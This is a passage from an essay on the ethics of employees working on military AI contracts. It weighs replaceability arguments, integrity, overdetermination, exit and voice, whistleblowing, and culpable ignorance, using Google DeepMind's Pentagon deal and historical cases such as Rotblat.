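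The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, once suggested more simply that a worker's direct effect is typically close to zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It withdrew the claim in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) and apologised for having been slow to correct people who misused it. The article argues that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, and that the next applicant is probably worse because the employer chose this one first. The person who would have taken the job is also free to do something else, which could be better or worse than what the first worker would have done. The article concludes that nobody should assume the harm away, because even half of a large harm is large.

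Evidence from Germany suggests that employers find it difficult to replace people. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) compared about 34,000 small firms in which a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody had. The remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6 per cent in the following year, with the gains concentrated among people in the same occupation as the dead colleague. If outsiders were perfect substitutes, the firms would have hired someone without changing anyone else's pay. Jäger and colleagues estimate from such effects that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of a year's salary. All the firms had fewer than 30 employees, so a company the size of Google would probably find it easier to replace people. But the costs were higher where few outsiders had the right skills, which is often true of specialised engineers.

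### One worker fewer in a labour market

Economists have a simple way to estimate how many jobs disappear when one person leaves a labour market. When she leaves, employers have to offer slightly higher wages to attract other people. Some people accept the higher wage, but some employers decide they need fewer staff at that wage.

The result depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when wages go up by 1 per cent. The elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which the number of people employers want falls when wages go up by 1 per cent. On average, one withdrawal cuts employment by:

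`d / (s + d)`

Suppose that 1,000 people work in the market, s is 3 and d is 1. After one of them leaves, wages rise by 0.025 per cent. That attracts 3 × 0.025 per cent of 1,000 people, or 0.75 of a person, and leads employers to cut 0.25 of a job. Together these account for the worker who left, so employment falls by 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25. On average, about one withdrawal in four leaves the market with one job fewer.

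If the two elasticities are equal, the answer is a half. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* explains that the answer always lies between zero and one in this model, and that economists seldom know the elasticities for a particular industry. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggests a range of 0.2 to 0.8 in a comment on Ben Kuhn's blog post *Replaceability arguments are overblown*.

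The model doesn't hold in some markets. If the state licenses only a fixed number of people, someone on the waiting list replaces anyone who withdraws, and total employment doesn't change. At the other extreme, some firms hire every applicant who is good enough. Kuhn gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example and argues that anyone who declines a job there leaves it with one fewer worker. One of his commenters replies that such a firm may gradually lower its standards if fewer good people apply, so the long-run effect would be closer to what the ordinary model predicts.

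The formula gives a Google employee only part of the answer. It counts jobs in a whole labour market, but Google can also replace someone who leaves a drone project by moving over an employee from advertising, so the advertising team ends up a worker short, not the drone project. If enough staff refused the work that Google had to give up a contract, the Pentagon could turn to a competitor such as OpenAI or xAI. So an engineer who wants to know what difference she makes has to consider who would replace both her and her company.

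### George the chemist

In the last row of the table, the replacement is more productive than the engineer, so declining makes things worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case like this in 1973. George, a chemist with a young family, is struggling to find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who will push the research forward much faster.

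A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to people's well-being, would say that George should obviously accept. His family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse that utilitarians could not explain. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and he would have to act against it simply because somebody else was keen to make them. Williams called this an attack on his integrity. He also thought each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, which utilitarians overlook when they hold George equally responsible for what his rival would do if George refused.

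Mayrhofer sounded much like George when he said that he neither could nor would take part in harming people. He didn't claim that Google would sell less to the Pentagon without him.

Williams thought other considerations could outweigh integrity. In another of his stories, soldiers in a small South American town are about to shoot twenty captives, and offer to free nineteen if a foreign visitor shoots the other. Williams supposed that the visitor should probably do it. He objected that utilitarians find the answer too easy and can't see why it should trouble the visitor at all. So an engineer who appeals to integrity still has to consider how much other people would suffer if she refused.

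MacAskill accepts what Williams says about George but doubts that it applies to many others. Plenty of young people have no deep commitment against working for an oil company or a bank. Others may have misunderstood their own commitment. Someone who opposes oil companies because she cares about the climate might do more for the climate by working for one and donating her pay. Friedrich Engels hated his job in a capitalist firm but used the money to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving. That seems right about Engels, but his salary went straight to the cause he believed in, while George's would go on rent and food.

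Glover is less sympathetic to Williams. He discusses the integrity objection as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark in his Nobel lecture that lies may rule the world, but not with his help. Other people may suffer so that someone who lives by this principle can keep his hands clean. Glover also points out that strong moral feelings can be mistaken. An atheist with a religious childhood may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday morning, and we wouldn't say he lost his integrity by ignoring the feeling. But George's opposition to chemical weapons is different, because he has good reasons for it and would still hold them after thinking the matter through.

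A consequentialist can often reach Williams's answer by another route. Glover lists side effects that the weapons scientist forgets when he says that someone else will do the work:

- He could do useful research instead, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful.
- If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he publicly refuses, he may make it slightly less respectable.
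- Having refused, he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he takes the job meaning to work slowly, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

Glover admits that these considerations won't always be enough to justify refusing. A scientist with little influence, a large family and hardly any chance of another job might do more good by accepting, and George's situation is very close to this. So a consequentialist might advise a famous scientist to refuse a job and an unknown one to accept it, even if their objections to the work were the same.

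### Harms with more causes than they need

Another reply is that the difference one person makes is the wrong thing to measure. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined two people shooting him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. His death is overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. He would have died even if one gunman had not fired, so if only the difference each person made counted, neither would have harmed him.

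Parfit thought this was absurd. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference on its own. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. That group includes both gunmen but not a passer-by, because the victim would have lived if the gunmen alone had acted differently.

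Parfit's account handles large projects fairly well. Suppose 50 engineers each add a safety-critical part to an unlawful weapon, and the air force would have accepted it with any 45 of the parts. No single engineer's part is needed, but any six of the engineers could have stopped the weapon by withholding their parts together. Each engineer belongs to some such group of six, so on his account none of them can clear herself by saying that the other 49 were enough.

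It is less clear that Parfit has an answer to the case of the weapons scientist. Both gunmen fired, but if George takes the job, his rival never does the research he would otherwise have done. In a closer case of Parfit's, one person gives him a slow poison and a second kills him before it can take effect. The second killer shortens his life by only minutes, yet Parfit counts both as members of the group that harmed him. But the poisoner, unlike George's rival, has already done something terrible. If we put the rival in the group because he was willing to take the job, we would have to say that unsuccessful applicants for a weapons job share responsibility for weapons they never worked on.

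People who believe that harming is wrong in itself can object to this view without appealing to what the group does. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a victim whom a hitman is about to shoot. It would still be wrong for someone else to shoot the victim a moment earlier, even though the victim would lose almost nothing. The objection is strong when a worker does the harm herself, and weaker when she only helps a customer who might use her work to harm someone.

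### Whether everyone can use the excuse

Kutz complained that if making no difference cleared one of the Dresden airmen, it would clear them all. The argument from replaceability seems to have the same fault. If a hundred engineers could build a surveillance system and the job needs only one, whoever takes it can truthfully say that any of the other 99 would have done it, so by this argument nobody is to blame for the system.

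Glover rejects the objection that asks what would happen if everyone reasoned like that. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that we have to describe accurately what everyone would be doing. The scientist proposes that scientists work on chemical weapons only when someone equally good would otherwise take the job, and if everyone followed that rule, the outcome would be no worse than it is now. Leaving out the facts about what other people will do gives a different answer but can lead to disaster. For example, a country might disarm because the world would be safer if every country did, and its enemies might then destroy it.

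Consequentialists have better replies. One is that the excuse can't be completely true of everyone in a real labour market. In the market of 1,000 people above, each withdrawal cuts employment by an average of 0.25 jobs, so if 200 people withdraw, about 50 jobs disappear. Those who stay therefore can't all say that their leaving would change nothing.

Another reply is that a worker can affect what her colleagues do. Glover describes spirals, in which the number of people acting in a certain way influences how many others join them. People are more willing to vote for a small party if it did well last time, so a vote can matter even when the party has no chance of winning. Likewise, one engineer's refusal may make it easier for the next to refuse. Whether resignations have this effect is an empirical question, and Glover concedes that usually nobody can predict when a spiral will start or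 how far it will go.

Consequentialists also distinguish between judging an act and judging the person who did it. Glover thinks we can admire the character of someone who follows the Solzhenitsyn principle and still think the decision was wrong. By the same reasoning, we can think badly of the engineer who cheerfully builds the surveillance system, even if her taking the job left the world no worse. And if blaming each of the hundred engineers would make them more reluctant to do the work, a consequentialist has a reason to blame whichever of them does it. But a reason to treat her as blameworthy doesn't show that she deserves blame, so it won't satisfy someone who believes she does.

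Glover admits that things could go badly if most people accepted his view, because they tend to favour themselves and would misjudge the consequences. He thinks a consequentialist may sometimes have to keep the right answer secret, as the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had suggested in the nineteenth century. This is consistent, but an engineer who finds the replaceability argument convincing should ask whether she is one of the people who can safely use it, since accepting it would let her keep her salary.

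### How people use the excuse

Economists have tested how people use the excuse that their own choice makes no difference when real money is at stake. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered participants money for agreeing to kill mice. Some decided alone whether one mouse would die. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if even one member chose the money, eight mice died. A significantly larger share agreed to the killing in groups than alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech report that the effect grew when people repeated the experiment, and that it depended mainly on whether people believed their own choice would decide the outcome.

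The number of mice a person can expect to save by objecting depends heavily on those beliefs. If each of the other seven members has a 50 per cent chance of choosing to kill, the chance that all seven object is only 1 in 128, so the eighth would save an average of 8/128, or one-sixteenth, of a mouse by objecting. But if each of the others has only a 10 per cent chance of choosing to kill, all seven object 48 per cent of the time, and an eighth objection saves nearly four mice on average. That is more than the one mouse a person can save by deciding alone. So someone who is too cynical about the group will think her choice matters much less than it does.

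The experiment by Ziegler and colleagues is closer to a market. Five buyers and five sellers traded for money, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version, each person could make one trade per round, and in another, up to three. In both, a trader who held back could reduce the number of cancelled donations. In a third version, any trader could supply or buy everything, so if one held back, the others could still make just as many trades.

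In the single-trade market, 16 per cent of people tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. The figure was 32 per cent when the limit was three trades and 83 per cent when anyone could replace anyone else. A few greedy traders could not account for this, because most people took part and the result was the same in groups made up only of people with middling moral preferences. When the researchers gave some traders information suggesting that many others were active, those traders became more active too.

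Most participants had not persuaded themselves that the trades were fine. Asked about taking €1 instead of donating €1.50 outside any market, 841 of 1,022 called it socially inappropriate. Traders also rated trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, although they behaved very differently in them. In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues add that people who had been in the markets with several trades became too pessimistic about one another's morals. They saw the others trading and seem to have underestimated how many were doing it only because they expected to be replaced. Something similar could happen in an office where everyone privately dislikes a contract but takes the others' silence for approval.

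In other experiments, described in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) reported that participants did not use the replacement excuse when the selfish act was immoral under a social norm, but were more inclined to use it when there was no such norm. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) write only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. The UNICEF markets are evidence against relying on norms alone, since participants recognised a norm and most of them broke it.

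In 2013, Falk and Szech found that 45.9 per cent of people would kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, but 75.9 per cent did so in a market where each person could trade once. They concluded that markets erode morals. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir got the same result but traced it to repetition, because people in the market had made the decision several times and those deciding alone had made it only once. Ziegler and colleagues repeated the individual task as often as the markets, so repetition can't explain their figures.

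These experiments can show that people use the excuse when it is available, sometimes while recognising that others would disapprove. This gives an engineer reason to distrust her first guess that she is easy to replace, particularly if her evidence is that her colleagues haven't left.

These experiments can't show that the excuse is bad. In the third UNICEF market, it was largely true, because a trader who held back usually gave up her profit without saving a vaccine. A consequentialist could say that the 83 per cent made no mistake, and Williams could say that the rest were right to refuse, without either disputing the figures. The traders were also anonymous and equally able to trade, so none could set an example or withhold a rare skill, two of the main ways a worker who refuses might make a difference.

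## Refusing, resigning or staying to object

An employee who objects to a contract has more choices than the traders in those experiments, who could only trade or hold back. Her choices differ in whether she keeps helping with the work and whether anyone in the company still has to listen to her.

| What she does | Does she still contribute? | Can she still object from inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a transfer | Less, if the new job is unconnected | Yes |
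| Refuses a task | Not through that task | Yes, if she keeps her job |
| Objects to managers or on internal channels | Yes | Yes |
| Organises with colleagues | Yes, unless they stop work together | Yes, and with more weight |
| Gives information to the press or the authorities | Yes, while she stays | Perhaps not for long, if the company finds out |
| Resigns quietly | Only through past work | No |
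| Resigns publicly | Only through past work | No, but outsiders may listen |

Conscientious refusal, which means declining a particular task on moral grounds while keeping the job, works best when the objectionable work is separate from the rest of the job. An engineer could decline to adjust Gemini's safety filters for a military unit, but if her work is improving Gemini's reasoning, she can't opt out of only the military part, because every customer gets the same improvement. To stop contributing to military use, she would have to move to a product the Pentagon doesn't use, or leave.

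Even leaving can be slow. After resigning, Mayrhofer had to stay at Google until 31 August to serve out his notice, eWeek reports.

People also combine these options. Kirsch and Turner publicly attacked the Pentagon agreement while Google still employed them. Kirsch wrote that it contained "meaningless weasel words", according to Transformer. Biddle reports that when Liguori resigned, she sent her colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human" in the face of military work, so she was still trying to change the company as she left.

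### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and objecting from within it "voice". He had noticed that Nigeria's state railways kept performing badly even though lorries were taking their freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, and after that nobody complained loudly enough to make the railways improve.

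Hirschman thought that managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. But people who can leave easily have less reason to put effort into objecting. Objecting therefore works best when people could leave but feel enough loyalty to try to change things first.

In planning his campaign, Turner judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it might give way to a few people it could hardly replace. He settled on Dean, and several senior employees signalled that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. Turner imagined Dean telling Pichai that he couldn't stay if Google signed, and asking Pichai to help him stay. Turner drafted his 25-page proposal partly so that Dean would have specific terms to demand if Pichai offered vague promises.

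Turner avoided a plan that needed many people to threaten to leave together, because Google could offer the most senior of them a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. If a few accepted, the rest would doubt one another and stay.

A simple model shows what a threat needs. Let p be the chance, in the company's estimate, that the worker will really leave, L the cost of losing her, and C the cost of giving up the contract. The company has a financial reason to give in if:

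`p × L > C`

Suppose a famous scientist threatens to resign over a contract. Losing him would cost the company $500 million, and giving up the contract would cost $200 million. If the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he means it, the expected loss from his leaving is only $50 million, and the company signs. At 50 per cent the expected loss is $250 million, and the company has a reason to refuse. Refusing could cost much more than the contract is worth, though, given how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. Someone who threatens to leave and then stays also makes the next person's threat less believable.

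Once an employee has left, the company can no longer keep her by reversing its decision, and she loses her place in its internal arguments. On his last day, Turner used a DeepMind discussion channel to dispute Hassabis's claim that Google's principles hadn't changed, and many colleagues replied that they were disappointed. He can't post there now, and the people who can are, on average, probably less troubled by the contract than those who left. But after leaving he could publish the whole story, whereas during his internal campaign he had refused to talk to journalists even off the record.

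Dissenters who stay risk being ignored, as Hirschman illustrated with officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in Lyndon Johnson's administration. Their colleagues got used to them, and Johnson is said to have greeted one, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Having an official dissenter let everyone else feel they had heard the other side, and it made his objections predictable and easy to discount. James Thomson, who had worked in the administration, described a related problem he called the "effectiveness trap", in which an official keeps quiet today so that he will still have influence when something more important comes up. As policy gets worse, staying seems more important, so he may never find the right moment to resign.

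### When a worker must speak out

A worker is nearly always morally free to resign, though she may owe her employer notice and her family some thought. Going public with an employer's secrets is harder to justify, because she usually owes the company loyalty and confidentiality. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Richard De George proposed what became the standard conditions for whistleblowing. In his view, an employee may go public if:

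- the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public
- she has told her immediate superior about the danger and her moral concern
- her superior has done nothing effective, and she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

She has a duty to go public only if two more things are true:

- she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer
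- she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

De George applied this approach to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. He concluded that Ford's engineers had no duty to take their worries to the public.

By the end of April 2026, Turner had tried the internal channels. He had written to three chief executives and sent one of them a draft contract. If he was right about the danger, De George's conditions would have permitted him to go public. They would not have required him to, because he had no documents showing that Gemini had harmed anyone and little reason to expect the Pentagon to back down.

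Michael Davis, another philosopher, objected in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996) that these conditions don't fit famous whistleblowers. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, he and his colleagues argued that the cold might make the boosters' seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Boisjoly then told a presidential commission what happened. By then he couldn't save the crew, so a theory about preventing harm doesn't easily explain why he had to testify.

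Davis thought the duty came from complicity. If Boisjoly had kept quiet, the company would have used his work and his silence to mislead the public about its mistakes. In Davis's theory, an employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily and believes that it is doing serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to the wrong if she says nothing. Both beliefs must be justified and true. She needs neither evidence that would convince a stranger nor any prospect of success.

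Suppose an engineer who trained a targeting model finds a report that it has been selecting hospitals as targets, and a weather researcher finds the same report on a shared drive. The report's evidence is strong, but neither expects anyone to act on it. De George would not require either of them to publish it. Davis would require the engineer to, because she trained the model, but his theory gives the weather researcher no duty. That would be hard to accept if the researcher could easily stop the attacks by speaking out. We would have to add a general duty to prevent serious harm, and De George's conditions are a sensible limit on that duty for people who merely stumble on the evidence.

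Most of the Google protesters had nothing secret to reveal, because journalists had already reported the terms they disliked. By Davis's reasoning, though, an engineer who resigns quietly hasn't fulfilled her duty if her past work will go on contributing to a wrong that only she can expose.

Professional codes give less definite answers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, adopted its current Code of Ethics in 2018. It tells members to treat the public good as their central concern and to report signs of risks that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing about those risks, the code says whistleblowing "may be necessary", but it warns that careless reporting can also do harm. The code doesn't forbid work on weapons, but when a system is meant to cause harm, it requires those responsible to make sure that the harm is ethically justified and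 as small as possible.

An engineer who thinks an air strike is justified and a colleague who thinks it is murder could both quote that rule. The code also gives no guidance on when to resign. The ACM's harshest penalty is expulsion, and an expelled member can go on working because hardly anyone needs a licence to write software. The code can still help an engineer refuse a task, since she can tell her manager that she is following her profession's published standards.

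### The seat at the table

Hassabis has given the best-known argument for staying. Before and after Google bought DeepMind, he sought a structure to keep control of the technology partly out of Google's hands, which Pichai eventually refused. Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that he had first wanted safety arrangements that didn't depend on trusting anyone. He came to think that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that people who write firm principles years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He therefore worked to earn Google's trust, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up and could help decide it.

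This argument has some merit, because outsiders seldom see a contract before the company signs it, and executives who would ignore a petition may listen to a colleague who has helped them succeed.

Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, replies that Hassabis was at the table for all of these contracts, and that the Pentagon agreement made no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns. He grants that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but says the terms were close to the worst he could imagine. He doubts that a seat at the table would ever produce a binding term if it couldn't produce one on an issue this clear. In his longer essay, Turner adds that a person at the table faces the same pressure as a board, and also has shares in the company, friends among the other executives and a self-image tied to its success. Nobody outside can see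 what that person argued for.

The terms of other deals partly support Turner. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to adjust its own at the government's request. Google could therefore probably have obtained better terms on that point, even if OpenAI's contract has its own loopholes.

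A bad result doesn't prove that Hassabis had no influence, because nobody knows what Google would have signed without him. Google's withdrawal from the drone swarm contest after an ethics review also shows that people inside the company can sometimes stop a project. But that review could work only because there was a particular project to review. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon doesn't have to bring each new use to Google for approval, so Google will have far fewer decisions to make. Hassabis's position therefore gives him less influence over military uses of Gemini than it did before April.

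Kirsch independently reached the same conclusion as Turner in "Trust is not Governance", an essay he wrote while still at DeepMind. Turner proposes binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that executives can't quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation. Hassabis is right that a board can fail in a crisis, but under Turner's proposal the AI staff would at least have learned that management had overruled the board, whereas an executive who loses a private argument leaves no record of being overruled.

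Fortune (2026) reports that 98 per cent of Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid for union recognition, with the aim of ending the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI. One person told Nolan (2026) that a place in ethics reviews or on Alphabet's board could restore employees' leverage. Union representatives would answer to the staff who elected them, so they would be freer to anger management than Hassabis, whose seat depended on his standing with Pichai.

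Most employees can't make Hassabis's argument. An engineer who never sees a contract before it is signed can't justify staying by saying she influences contracts. She might justify it by the good her own work does, or by what she and her colleagues can achieve together.

### The 2018 pledge

Turner had a stronger complaint against Hassabis, Dean and Legg than against other colleagues who stayed, because all three had signed the 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. More than 5,000 people eventually signed it, and DeepMind signed as an organisation. Turner argues that a pledge binds people even when they must make sacrifices to keep it. He thinks that if someone signs and then stays while the company sells unrestricted AI to a military that wants such weapons, their next commitment will be less credible.

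The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a promise gives someone a reason to act and also a reason to disregard some of the considerations against acting. This seems right. An engineer who has signed a pledge is less free to weigh her salary and her other projects against the harm than one who never signed anything.

Hassabis might answer that the world has become more dangerous since 2018. Changed circumstances can release people from a promise, but this change is close to what the signatories had in mind. The pledge described autonomous weapons as dangerously destabilising for every country, and the signatories were plainly thinking about rivalry between states. If such rivalry could cancel the pledge, the pledge would never have constrained anyone much.

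The signatories' promise is less clear. They pledged not to "support" autonomous weapons, but Google sold a general model under a contract that at least discourages that use. A signatory could say that failing to forbid a use isn't the same as supporting it. Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He points out that the Pentagon asked for more money for autonomous weapons in 2026 than for the Marine Corps, so nobody at Google could think the use far-fetched.

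The word "support" is broad enough to make Turner's reading reasonable, but the pledge didn't require the same thing of every signatory. Dean helped lead Gemini, the product the Pentagon was buying, so on Turner's reading he could have kept the pledge only by stopping the deal, changing jobs or leaving. A signatory who worked on protein structures might have kept it without leaving Google. DeepMind employees who never signed made no personal promise, although some may have joined because the laboratory had signed.

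Turner doesn't insist that every signatory resign, as long as those who stay explain themselves publicly. A public explanation seems the minimum, because other people may have relied on the pledge when they chose an employer or signed it themselves, and a signatory who silently abandons it leaves them misinformed. But explaining the decision publicly doesn't by itself make it right to break the pledge.

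Dean and Hassabis changed roles three weeks after Turner published his essay, so his complaint that Dean was still at Google is out of date. Dean left to start Discovery Loop, and told the New York Times that its founders might make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He said he wanted more time for "the big picture", and will still work closely with Pichai on strategy, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. We can't tell from these explanations how either man interprets the pledge. Someone who stops supporting a thing keeps a promise not to support it, whatever their reason for stopping, but Dean stayed at Google for more than three months after the agreement.

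### Joseph Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is the scientist most often held up as an example to people in this position. He joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and he thought the Allies needed a bomb of their own to deter Hitler from using his. In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he recalls that in March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their attempt. He no longer had a reason to work on the bomb, so he asked to leave.

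Security officers accused Joseph Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he had to show that their evidence was false. They let him leave the Manhattan Project on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience before it produced a bomb.

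In Hirschman's terms, this was exit with almost no voice. Rotblat's colleagues never heard his reasons, so they couldn't be persuaded by them, and he didn't publish a full account for four decades. Leo Szilard, who worked for the project in Chicago, stayed and objected. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the Allies had published their surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

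Rotblat could hardly have spoken publicly, because the project was a wartime secret and disclosing it might have helped the enemy. But newspapers had already described the deal that Turner and Liguori objected to. Neither had a comparable wartime duty to stay silent about their reasons, although Liguori had signed a non-disparagement agreement.

Rotblat's case is most useful as an example of someone who accepted work for one purpose, kept checking whether that purpose still justified it, and noticed when the purpose disappeared. He thought most of his colleagues had no such scruples and were happy to let others decide what to do with the bomb. Of those with doubts, some told him they stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few because they feared for their careers. Unlike curiosity,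 the hope of saving lives was a real justification, and people who believed it had no need to leave as Rotblat did.

### What researchers said they would do

Most objectors have stayed to object, as Szilard did, rather than resigned like Rotblat, and researchers predicted this in a survey. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In September and October 2019, a little over a year after Google gave up Maven, 524 researchers responded, 17 per cent of those invited. Each considered two of three kinds of military work in the country where they worked or studied.

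Views depended heavily on the application. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for military logistics. Fifty-nine per cent supported Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract, and 9 per cent opposed it.

Zhang and colleagues then asked those who opposed an application what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Most said they would avoid the project, raise their concerns with a superior and sign a petition. Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75 per cent said they would avoid it, and 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. Of all the researchers who considered autonomous weapons, including those who did not oppose the work, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they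 would speak out in the media or online. Fewer than 1 per cent of opponents said they would do nothing.

The survey combined resigning with threatening to resign, which are very different in Hirschman's theory, so we can't tell how many respondents expected to leave. Respondents were also describing an imaginary situation, and were more likely to work at universities than the people who didn't reply. About a dozen people left Google over Maven, far fewer than 31 per cent of its staff, but Maven wasn't an autonomous weapon and most Google employees weren't machine learning researchers. The figures show what the field's researchers thought they ought to do in 2019, but are a poor forecast of resignations.

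More recently, hundreds of Google employees signed the petition to Dean and the April letter to Pichai, but only a handful have publicly resigned over the Pentagon agreement. Employees have also begun to organise across companies. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 people at rival AI laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Some of the signatories were chief scientists and company founders, so this wasn't simply a protest by staff against management. An appeal to government could lead to rules that bind every company at once, and no employer could then answer its staff by pointing to a competitor.

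## What workers know and can find out

An engineer can't refuse a task, object to it or resign over it unless she has some idea what it is for. Many employees have very little idea, and if their work later helps hurt somebody, they can say they didn't know. The strength of this excuse depends on why they didn't know.

Suppose a police force has used an image-search tool to follow journalists, and one of the engineers who built it didn't know. If her manager told her that the customer was a museum, and she had no reason to doubt it, her ignorance is innocent and we shouldn't blame her. If the name of the police force was on every bug report she handled, but she never wondered what the officers were searching for, she was negligent, because she took less care than we can expect of someone in her job. If she had begun to suspect something and asked her manager to leave her off any emails about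 the customer, this is wilful ignorance, because she chose not to find out so that she wouldn't have to act on what she learned.

Wilful ignorance is usually a poor excuse, because a worker who avoids finding out must already have suspected something. It is also common. In *Responsibility for strategic ignorance*, Wieland (2017) notes that many participants in laboratory studies avoid learning the consequences of their choices so that they can act selfishly, and that many shoppers avoid finding out about the working conditions behind what they buy.

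### Tracing ignorance back to a choice

Most of us would blame the negligent engineer at least a little. Gideon Rosen, who invented the husband with the untrustworthy arsenic dealer, thinks we are much too quick to do so. In *Culpability and Ignorance*, Rosen (2003) defends the principle that someone who acts from ignorance is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for the ignorance. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, sets out the longer argument that Rosen went on to build. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

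1. If someone does wrong without knowing it, she is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing.
2. She is to blame for not knowing only if her ignorance came from an earlier failure that was her own fault, such as neglecting to check.
3. That failure was her fault only if she knew at the time that she ought to check. If she didn't, we have to ask whether she was to blame for this further ignorance, and go back another step.
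4. So all blame leads back to a moment when she knowingly acted against her own judgement, which philosophers call akrasia.
5. We can never be confident that such a moment occurred, so we should suspend judgement about whether she is to blame.

Michael Zimmerman reasons the same way about the unread booklet at the gym. Suppose the negligent engineer skipped a briefing about the police force because she sincerely believed that briefings were for the sales team. To blame her, we would have to find an earlier occasion when she knowingly did wrong and came to hold that belief as a result, and there probably wasn't one.

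*Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999) applies the same reasoning to people who know the facts but are mistaken about right and wrong. Rosen supposes that President Truman was wrong to order the bombing of Hiroshima, but believed it was right after carefully reviewing the arguments on both sides. Rosen thinks Truman would not be to blame, because he did everything we could reasonably expect of him. By this reasoning, an engineer who thinks hard about a targeting system and wrongly concludes that it is justified is blameless, even if she knows exactly what it does.

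The last step of the argument is the easiest to reject. FitzPatrick points out that we often knowingly act against our own judgement. He can eat a heaped bowl of ice cream while knowing that he shouldn't, given his cholesterol. Guilt is good evidence of this, though not proof. An engineer who feels guilty as she deletes an unread email about a customer probably thinks she ought to read it.

Peels adds that people may quite often neglect to gather evidence while knowing that they should. Putting off opening a worrying letter is a familiar example. If he is right, then even by Rosen's standard we can blame the engineer who asked to be left off the emails, but not the one who never wondered about the police force.

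FitzPatrick thinks even she may be to blame. His example is Mr. Potter, a powerful businessman who believes his ruthless methods are permissible. FitzPatrick argues that Potter is to blame for this mistake if we could reasonably have expected him to do better, given his abilities and opportunities, and he failed to do so because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity. In his view, it doesn't matter whether Potter ever noticed these vices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Levy objects that Potter sees no reason to change his mind, so it isn't reasonable to expect him to.

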